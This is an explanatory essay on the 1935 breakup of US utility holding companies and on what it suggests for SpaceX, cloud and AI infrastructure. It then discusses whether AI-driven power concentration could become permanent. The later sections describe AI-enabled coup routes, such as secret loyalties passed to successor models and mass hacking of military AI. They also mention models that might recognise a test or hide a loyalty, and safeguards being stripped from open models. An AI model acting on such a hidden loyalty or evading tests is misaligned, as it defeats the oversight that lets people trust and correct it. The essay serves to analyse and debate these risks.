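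Other businesses a holding company kept had to be "reasonably incidental, or economically necessary or appropriate" to the utility. Huitt describes how the SEC applied this test to the North American Company. The company could keep coal mines that supplied one of its utilities and the 11-mile railroad that carried the coal. It had to sell a mine whose coal its utilities hadn't used in 35 years, along with parking lots, gas stations and an amusement park.

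Section 11 required a group to sell any holdings that didn't meet its requirements, even if the group had treated its customers well. Merger law, by contrast, usually requires the government to show that a particular deal will harm competition. Huitt argues that courts had been timid about breaking up companies under the older antitrust laws and were poorly equipped to supervise a breakup. The SEC could assign accountants and engineers to the work for years.

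### Seventeen years to finish

The industry nearly stopped section 11 in Congress. The House removed the breakup requirement from the bill, and members received huge numbers of telegrams against it. A Senate committee found that Hopson's company had sent many of the telegrams in the names of people who knew nothing about them. The scandal helped Roosevelt's supporters win a compromise, and he signed the Act in August 1935.

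Holding companies then filed dozens of lawsuits. The government picked one company, Electric Bond and Share, for a test case and promised not to punish the others for not registering while it was pending. The Supreme Court upheld the registration requirement in March 1938, and the value of registered assets more than tripled within a year. The Court didn't uphold section 11 until 1946. By then the companies had disposed of their interests in 399 subsidiaries with more than $6 billion in assets. The SEC had largely finished the breakup by 1952.

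The number of registered holding companies fell from 142 in 1939 to 15 in 1995, but fewer disappeared than this suggests, because a group that shrank into one state could become exempt from registration. Staats (1977), then head of Congress's audit office, reported that the SEC regulated only 14 of about 100 remaining holding company systems. In *Organizational Form and Firm Performance*, Pérez-González (2015) measures the breakup better by following individual utilities. More than 40% of those in the sample became independent of any holding company.

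The change lasted. *The great pyramids of America* (Kandel, Kosenko and colleagues, 2019) finds that pyramidal business groups were widespread in the US economy in the 1930s and are almost absent now. By contrast, after India's Supreme Court banned private companies from using the Aadhaar ID system in 2018, the government began to reopen it to them within months.

### Did the breakup help?

The breakup didn't ruin the industry, though its opponents had predicted it would. Americans' electricity use doubled every decade from 1935 to 1970, and the price fell from 60 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1930 to 7 cents in 1970, in 1993 dollars. Bigger power plants and better transmission lines explain much of this, so these figures aren't evidence that the breakup lowered prices.

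Pérez-González compares utilities that became independent with those that stayed in groups. More scattered groups had to sell more of their companies, regardless of quality, which helps separate the effect of independence from other differences. The independent utilities were more productive and profitable, grew faster and paid more dividends. There was also evidence that holding companies had taken money from customers and small investors.

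Share prices suggest a different conclusion. *The Public Utility Pyramids* (Mahoney, 2012) found that when the Act seemed more likely to pass, shares in both the top holding companies and their subsidiaries fell. Mahoney concludes that ordinary shareholders had benefited from a controlling owner. That may be true, but shareholders can also benefit when a utility overcharges its customers. Investors in 1935 were also guessing what the breakup would do, whereas Pérez-González could measure its effects afterwards. I don't think the share prices contradict Pérez-González's results strongly enough to justify the pyramids.

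The case for repeal was stronger by the 1980s, when the SEC itself asked Congress to repeal the Act. Even Geddes, in *Time to Repeal the Public Utility Holding Company Act*, grants that the old structure had helped hide abuses. But by then companies had to disclose far more about their finances, and courts had given state regulators more freedom. The SEC staff wrote in 1995 that the Act's costs, including lost economies of scale, often exceeded its benefits to investors. They still wanted regulators to have access to the companies' books.

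The Act also kept out investors with other businesses. Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's conglomerate, put up most of the money for the utility owner MidAmerican but kept its share of the votes just below 10% until the repeal. Melnyk and Lamb argue that such restrictions had discouraged investment in power plants and lines.

Congress had already exempted some power producers from the 1935 act in 1978 and 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Repeal of the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935*. In 2005 it repealed the act, effective February 2006, ending the rule that limited what holding companies could own. A replacement law still lets federal and state regulators see the companies' books when they need them to set prices.

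This matters for AI because one company can now more easily own both electric utilities and data centers. The investment firm Blackstone, which owns the data center company QTS, applied in August 2025 to buy the parent of a Texas utility. The AI Now Institute's *Corporate Power* cites that application as part of a wider takeover of energy companies by private equity. Section 11 would probably have made Blackstone choose between the utility and many of its other businesses.

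### Clouds, AI models and rockets

Structural separation bars the owner of one layer from owning another, or requires it to sell the other. AI Now suggests several versions, including a ban on cloud companies developing foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like Claude and Gemini. This ban would force Google to choose between its cloud and Gemini, and might force SpaceX to choose between renting out Colossus and developing Grok. If SpaceX had to choose, Anthropic would no longer depend on a direct competitor for part of its computing.

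Denning (2026), in *Is Musk Too Big to Foil?*, mentions that future regulators might seek to separate SpaceX's businesses, such as AI computing and telephone service. His argument could extend to separating rockets from Starlink, although he doesn't specifically call for that.

Copying section 11 might not protect competing satellite companies. Such a law might force SpaceX to give up its social network, which is about as unrelated to launching rockets as an amusement park is to supplying electricity. But Starlink's satellites need rockets much as North American's power plants needed coal, so SpaceX could argue for keeping both. It might also defend keeping its AI business by citing its plans to put computers in orbit, because one decision under the old law accepted a planned connection between two businesses. A law meant to protect competing satellite companies would have to explicitly prohibit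 joint ownership of rockets and satellites.

Separation removes a supplier's reason to favor its own business, but the supplier can still cut off customers. For example, an independent cloud company could cut off Anthropic over a disputed bill or a government demand. Several owners would find it harder, though, to make the kind of joint threat that Clayton and colleagues describe.

Open access lets a company keep its combined businesses but requires it to serve competitors. Denning suggests treating SpaceX's launches more like a railroad or utility, with access for rival satellite networks at transparent prices until competition catches up. In 1996, US electricity regulators similarly required owners of transmission lines to offer other power producers the same terms they gave themselves.

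A published price alone wouldn't be enough to protect competitors. If Starlink and a competitor both pay $70 million for a launch that costs SpaceX $20 million, as in the earlier example, only the competitor really loses the extra $50 million. A regulator would have to cap the price near cost, perhaps at $25 million, and check that SpaceX doesn't always schedule competitors last.

Governments can also reduce their dependence by buying from several suppliers. Denning suggests that Congress require this in more space and defense budgets. *US Big Tech and the US Government* (2026), a report from the British think tank Common Wealth, proposes that governments use their purchases to support public alternatives to the big cloud providers.

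A second supplier usually costs more, but the protection can be worth the money. The agency in the earlier cutoff example would lose $180 million over 90 days without its cloud. With a second supplier that could take over in 15 days, it would lose $30 million. If keeping that supplier ready costs an extra $10 million a year, the agency comes out ahead on average when the chance of a cutoff is more than 1 in 15 each year. A second supplier might still be worth it at a lower risk, since an army or a benefits office can't treat a long stoppage as just another expense. But the protection depends on the two suppliers not sharing a data center or rocket company.

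### Limits on use

All these measures change who owns the infrastructure or who can buy its services. A limit on use instead forbids the owner from using it in a particular way. For example, a legislature could ban companies from remotely shutting down or slowing an essential service without a court order.

A ban on remote slowdowns would address the October cap on Starshield more directly than a breakup would. If SpaceX had sold xAI and its rocket business years earlier, the remaining satellite company could still have slowed Ukraine's drones. Under the ban, anyone who wanted the cap would have had to give a judge their reasons first.

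The rule would need exceptions. In February 2026 SpaceX cut off Russian units at Ukraine's request, and people could have died if it had had to wait weeks for a hearing. The law could allow the rightful customer to ask for a cutoff, and let suppliers act at once against an attack if a court reviewed the decision within days. The ban would also have to cover slowdowns and withheld updates, since an owner could otherwise obey it and still make the service useless.

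A limit on what a company owns is easier to check than a limit on how it uses what it owns. Anyone with the share register can see whether SpaceX still owns a social network, but investigators need the company's logs to find out who changed a speed setting. A use limit also covers only the abuses that legislators thought of. But it can take effect much sooner than a breakup, and it lets the company keep useful connections between its businesses. Congress used both kinds of limit in 1935, when it broke up the electricity holding companies and barred those that remained from borrowing from their own utilities.

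No American shutdown rule could fully protect foreign customers from the American government, because Congress could write an exception for sanctions. Someone in Karim Khan's position would then be no safer than before.

### Efficiency, China and political revenge

The objection that breakups reduce efficiency is strongest for rockets and satellites. Insull's utilities in different states often had little to do with one another, so separating them lost few practical benefits. If Starlink were separated from SpaceX, it might lose its savings on launches. The good results of the utility breakup are therefore much stronger evidence for selling unrelated businesses than for splitting rockets from satellites.

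Opponents of a breakup also warn that it would weaken the United States against China. Common Wealth observes that the big technology companies have used this argument for years to discourage regulation, including at a congressional hearing in 2020. The argument could still be right, because a breakup could distract managers and delay investment. If the process took as long as the utilities' breakup, AI might have changed beyond recognition by the time it ended. But a data center can keep running after it is sold, and China's own AI companies compete fiercely with one another. A country with several launch companies would also be less vulnerable if one rocket were grounded.

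The political danger worries me most. Denning reports that Musk spent almost half a billion dollars on the Republican midterm campaign, and Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. If they wrote a law that applied only to SpaceX, it would look like revenge, even if they had good reasons for it. The Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic already shows how an official can use a security law against a company that refuses a demand.

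The 1935 Act partly shows how to keep a government from singling out an opponent for a breakup. Its definitions covered a whole industry, and companies could challenge it in court before the government punished them for not registering. A modern law could set a size threshold and name the layers that nobody may own together, so that it would apply to Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as to Musk. Exemptions would need particular care, because a government might still use them to spare its friends.

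## Could control of infrastructure become permanent?

A law broke up the electricity pyramids, but it was later repealed. Some researchers fear that AI could make a future concentration of power much harder to undo, because the people who held it would no longer need anyone else's cooperation.

### How much concentration is extreme

Stead and Hobbs set three conditions in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*: AI helps one actor or a small group gain power, they use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* (2026) gives a shorter definition, in which a small group gains "durable control over the lives of everyone else."

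Neither definition sets a numerical threshold beyond "majority" or specifies how many years count as durable. By most measures, though, the world is far from meeting them. *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's profile for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, notes that Walmart, the company with the most revenue, takes in about 0.6% of world GDP. SpaceX's third-quarter revenue of $14.6 billion, annualized, would be about 0.05%. Revenue is a poor measure of power, however, since one speed limit on a SpaceX satellite service mattered far more to Ukraine than the company's share of the world economy would suggest.

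Abu Dhabi's ruling family owns more layers than SpaceX does, but it held power long before AI and governs only about 4 million people.

### Rulers have needed people who could refuse

On December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Many soldiers were slow to act and avoided using force. Lawmakers got inside and voted within about three hours to end martial law. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the next April and gave some of the credit for the vote to citizens who had resisted and to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders passively.

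The argument that control could become permanent starts from rulers' dependence on other people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that security forces can refuse an order, overthrow a government or let others overthrow it. Officials use their own judgment when they apply the law, and tax collection relies on most people paying without resistance, so even a dictator has to keep enough of these people content.

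Suppose an unlawful order takes 1,000 people to carry out, and each has a 1% chance of refusing or telling a journalist. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses or tells a journalist is about 1 in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and the order takes only ten people, the chance is about 90%.

People influence one another, and one person's refusal rarely stops an operation. SpaceX's staff carried out Musk's order to cut coverage near Kherson in 2022 even though it shocked some of them. An AI system can also refuse orders if its developer has trained it to. But 1,000 copies of the same model will probably all make the same choice, so the people who train and configure it largely decide for all of them.

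Workers have similar leverage over owners, because a strike costs the employer money for as long as the work isn't done. If AI and robots can do the work, a strike puts little pressure on the employer.

### Organizing resistance on someone else's infrastructure

People with no leverage at work can still protest, but they need phones, money and a way to travel. In June 2022, customers of several rural banks in China's Henan province planned to protest in the city of Zhengzhou because they couldn't withdraw their savings. Officials turned 1,317 customers' Covid health codes red regardless of whether they were ill, which barred them from trains and public buildings. After an outcry, the city punished five officials. In July a large crowd protested anyway, and regulators soon began to repay some customers.

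The health codes delayed the protest but did not end it, partly because people could still use other layers, such as social media, to tell the country what had happened. An owner of several layers could have cut off their phones and payments too. AI could also search travel, payment and message records for likely organizers. Kulveit and colleagues think a sufficiently advanced state might shut down unrest before it put any real pressure on the government.

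Control of computing would further disadvantage the government's opponents. If every large cloud company turned them away, they could use only the AI models that fit on their own machines to analyze the government's actions or defend themselves against hackers. Cutting off a whole district's electricity is a cruder weapon because it also angers the government's supporters there, but a utility with remotely controlled meters can disconnect a single address.

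Even a ruler who could defeat every protest would eventually die or face a foreign rival. 80,000 Hours argues that AI could remove these limits too. A government run by AI systems might keep following a dead leader's values, and a ruler who controlled the whole world would have no foreign rivals. Stead and Hobbs add that a society might come to depend so heavily on the AI systems that switching them off would do too much harm.

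### Coups, incentives and drift

People who make this argument disagree about who would end up with the power and whether anyone would have planned it.

A coup is the most deliberate route. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar describe it in their 2025 paper *AI-Enabled Coups*. 80,000 Hours lists three ways to gain control of enough military AI:

- A head of state could have the systems trained to obey a person instead of the law.
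- A developer could give a model a secret loyalty, and the model could pass it on to later models that it helped to build.
- An attacker could hack many systems at once.

A coup might not need a large force. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967. Small coups can succeed because other units hesitate, and AI could help the plotters keep those units confused. But Hadshar acknowledges that seizing one government might still be a long way from making all the important decisions in the world.

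In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine warn that today's power structures could become "permanent and frozen" even if nobody plots to make them so. They compare AI to oil. A government that relies on oil revenue has less reason to educate its people or listen to them, because it doesn't need their taxes. If AI companies replaced workers and came to supply most of a state's revenue, its government would have the same weak incentives.

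Drago and Laine's own evidence shows that oil wealth alone doesn't determine how well a country's people live. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Norway did better than both, probably because it was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. Drago and Laine doubt that autocracies could copy Oman once they have advanced AI. They cite research suggesting that Gulf rulers built welfare states partly because they feared revolt, and AI surveillance could remove that fear.

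Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans in general could lose control without any person or AI system trying to take it. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions may lose business to a faster competitor that doesn't, and countries face the same pressure from their rivals. Pay for labor makes up about 60% of US GDP. If AI did most of the work, households would lose most of their income and, with it, much of their influence over what companies produce.

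Governments could tax AI companies and give people the money. But the public would then depend on the state for its income, and the state would no longer need the public's taxes. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state. In their milder scenario, people live comfortably but have little say. In the worst one, they can't afford enough land and energy to live on.

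| | Who gains power | Does anyone intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| *AI-Enabled Coups* | A political leader, an official or the head of an AI company | Yes |
| The Intelligence Curse | States and companies that control AI, and owners of things it needs | No plan needed |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Possibly no human at all | No |
| 80,000 Hours | A small number of people | Sometimes |

A deliberate takeover and gradual automation would need different remedies. An audit might find that an AI system is secretly loyal to someone, but there is no conspirator to find if thousands of organizations each replace their staff with AI for ordinary business reasons. Breaking up SpaceX would make it harder for Musk to misuse several layers of infrastructure at once, but the new companies would still compete to automate.

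### What AI and robots have replaced by late 2026

Armies have replaced soldiers with machines in some of the most dangerous jobs. In December 2024, Ukraine's Khartiia brigade reported attacking Russian positions north of Kharkiv with only drones and ground robots. People controlled the machines remotely, so the army still depended on operators who could refuse orders. 80,000 Hours quotes a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus of a 30% chance that a G20 country will field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030.

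AI has taken over parts of many administrative jobs, but it is hard to say how many whole jobs it has replaced. Outages became more common at US Social Security as it cut jobs, so the cuts don't show that AI could do the work of the staff who left. In Abu Dhabi, an official still makes the final decision on a shipment of coffee.

AI agents are much better at tasks with answers that someone can check quickly than at open-ended work, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe this gap as growing in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Running a ministry or a police force also involves many decisions that nobody can check quickly. But Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving fast and plan to repeat the test regularly.

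The argument that control could become permanent is weakest on maintenance, which still requires people. People took weeks to restore South Korea's government systems after the Daejeon fire, and Tesla's humanoid robots don't yet do work that other people depend on. Drago and Laine themselves expect limits in robotics to slow the transformation of the physical world.

| Step in the argument | Evidence by late 2026 |
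|---|---|
| An owner can cut off people who depend on its services | Strong, for example from Ukraine and the prosecutor's email |
| AI lets an organization act with fewer staff | Partial, and hard to separate from worse service |
| Rulers no longer need soldiers and police to agree | Mostly a forecast |
| Control of several layers defeats organized resistance | Partial, since the Zhengzhou protest went ahead |
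| Machines maintain the infrastructure without human help | A forecast |
| No rival, successor or public body can reverse the result | A forecast |

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that evidence for one step in such a chain doesn't necessarily support the rest. If each of the six steps had an 80% chance of following the earlier ones, the whole chain would have a 26% chance of happening. At 50% each, it would have less than a 2% chance. These numbers are illustrative, and other routes to the same outcome would add to the risk.

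### Competition and rivalry

No company has a monopoly on AI models. The US Defense Department replaced Claude in about seven months, and SpaceX rents computers to competitors whose models are better than its own. A supplier that abuses its customers may lose them, and other powerful people have strong reasons to stop a rival from taking over. Even Musk couldn't get the boards of SpaceX and Tesla to agree on a merger.

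Competition is weaker among the companies that supply AI chips. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and that TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. A more fundamental problem is that customers may have a choice of ten AI suppliers while workers have no leverage over any of them. Competition is a good defense against a single dictator, but it drives the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

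Rivalry between countries also makes permanence less likely, because a government that treats its people as useless might fall behind one that doesn't, or lose a war. 80,000 Hours replies that AI could speed up AI research so much that one developer or country pulled far ahead. A country that started with half of world output and grew by 30% a year, while everyone else grew by 3%, would have 99% after about 20 years. But it would need to keep its technology from spreading throughout that period, and Hadshar thinks it would also have to start with more than half of world output and give up some of the benefits of trade.

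Drago and Laine expect slower progress and several competing powers. In that case, no single ruler would control the world, but several entrenched governments could still coexist. 80,000 Hours raises the possibility that AI would let states make binding promises to one another, and that one regime could then use threats to make the others promise to recognize it forever.

### Machines break and institutions move slowly

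A ruler who replaced people with machines would depend on chips, cables, cooling and spare parts. The cable fault in London and the Iranian attacks in the UAE showed that data centers can be vulnerable. In the earlier warehouse example, two of 100 robots broke down each week. A robot police force that failed at that rate would lose half its robots in 25 weeks if nobody repaired them. The technicians who made those repairs would therefore have some of the leverage that soldiers had lost.

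The ruler could build spare data centers or train robots to do repairs. There would be far fewer technicians than soldiers in an army, so they would be easier to pay well and watch closely. A breakdown wouldn't necessarily return power to the public, and might just leave people without electricity or benefits. The fragility of the infrastructure is therefore a better reason to doubt that control would be permanent than to doubt that it would do serious harm.

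Kapoor and colleagues think the pace of change will depend more on people and organizations than on AI's capabilities. They build on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that calls AI "normal" in the way electricity and the internet are. Before an agency can hand a task to AI, it has to change its procedures, train its staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes. Laws and professional rules slow adoption further. The delay gives voters and courts time to notice a problem and respond.

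Institutions may not use the time gained by delay well, and court decisions may not last. India's court-ordered ban on private use of Aadhaar, for example, did not last. The argument by Kulveit and colleagues doesn't depend on fast change, because it is about where the incentives lead. Officials can also remove the institutions that slow change down, and 80,000 Hours worries that rapid AI progress could make election cycles too slow to matter. Kapoor and colleagues agree that institutions need serious reform and don't claim that existing ones will be enough.

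The danger would be smaller if AI progress stalled for a long time before AI could do most physical and open-ended work, because rulers would still depend on people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios assume uninterrupted progress.

### Delegation, comfort and permanent loss

People can hand over decisions without losing power if they can take those decisions back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls human disempowerment permanent only when humanity has lost both meaningful influence over its long-term future and any realistic means of restoring it. A city that lets AI run its traffic lights hasn't come close to this if engineers can replace the system and voters can dismiss the mayor. Even in Abu Dhabi, where residents can't vote, AI-run infrastructure wouldn't meet this definition while the world still has other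 governments and suppliers.

80,000 Hours mentions three reasons concentrated power might also turn out less badly than its critics fear: AI could make everyone rich, a completely secure ruler would have less reason to torture opponents, and competent, well-meaning people might end up in charge. Hadshar finds these possibilities unconvincing. Even if people were well off, they would still depend on their ruler's goodwill, and they would have no way to respond if the ruler or a successor stopped treating them well.

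This reply gives persuasive reasons why permanent concentration would be bad, but no reason to think it more likely. History offers little support for treating any arrangement as final. But earlier rulers always needed human soldiers and workers, so their record may be a poor guide if that dependence ends.

### The danger of spreading AI widely

Spreading powerful AI among more people could make misuse easier, even though it seems the obvious defense against concentrated power. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, worry that one person with AI could do what once took a team of experts, such as designing a biological weapon. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on AI risks, notes in a project summary that users can easily strip the safeguards from an open model by training it further.

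Suppose one person in a million would use a dangerous model to kill large numbers of people. A billion users would include about 1,000 such people, while a group of 1,000 approved users would probably include none. But the group might well include somebody who wanted to seize power, and its members would have a capability that nobody else could match.

Fewer AI developers might also mean less pressure to skimp on safety. 80,000 Hours accepts this, but replies that competition to become the only remaining developer could make everyone more reckless. It suggests releasing capabilities widely when that is safe, and otherwise giving access to several trusted bodies, including Congress and independent auditors. These bodies could then check what a company or government was doing without giving the public access to dangerous capabilities. But they would have to be independent of one another, which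 is hard to arrange when one government appoints them all.

Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want more work on resilience, society's ability to withstand misuse and recover from it. If a city can detect an outbreak early and make vaccines quickly, it has less need to give one company or agency control over who may use AI.

### What would count as evidence

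Some of the disagreement is about things that people can observe.

| Question | Would support the case for permanence | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Where does government revenue come from? | AI companies pay a large and growing part of it | Most still comes from people's work and spending |
| Who can refuse an order? | Armed AI systems obey one leader without separate operators | Several independent people have to approve, and some do refuse |
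| Who repairs the machines? | Robots build and fix data centers, power lines and one another | Owners still need many human technicians |
| Do leads in AI last? | One developer's lead keeps growing for years | Competitors keep catching up |
| Can the public reverse a decision? | Owners keep getting around courts and voters | Reversals take effect and last |

Revenue is the easiest to measure. As a rough benchmark, Drago and Laine note that corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If AI companies' taxes approached those oil shares, their argument would look much stronger. Even then, as Norway shows, the outcome would depend on how well a country's institutions already worked.

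Refusal is much harder to measure, because nobody knows whether soldiers will obey an unlawful order until someone gives one. Governments can test AI systems more safely, for example by having an independent team give a military model simulated orders to arrest lawmakers or block an election. Compliance would be a clear warning, but refusal would be only mildly reassuring, since the model might have recognized the test or have a hidden loyalty that those orders didn't trigger.
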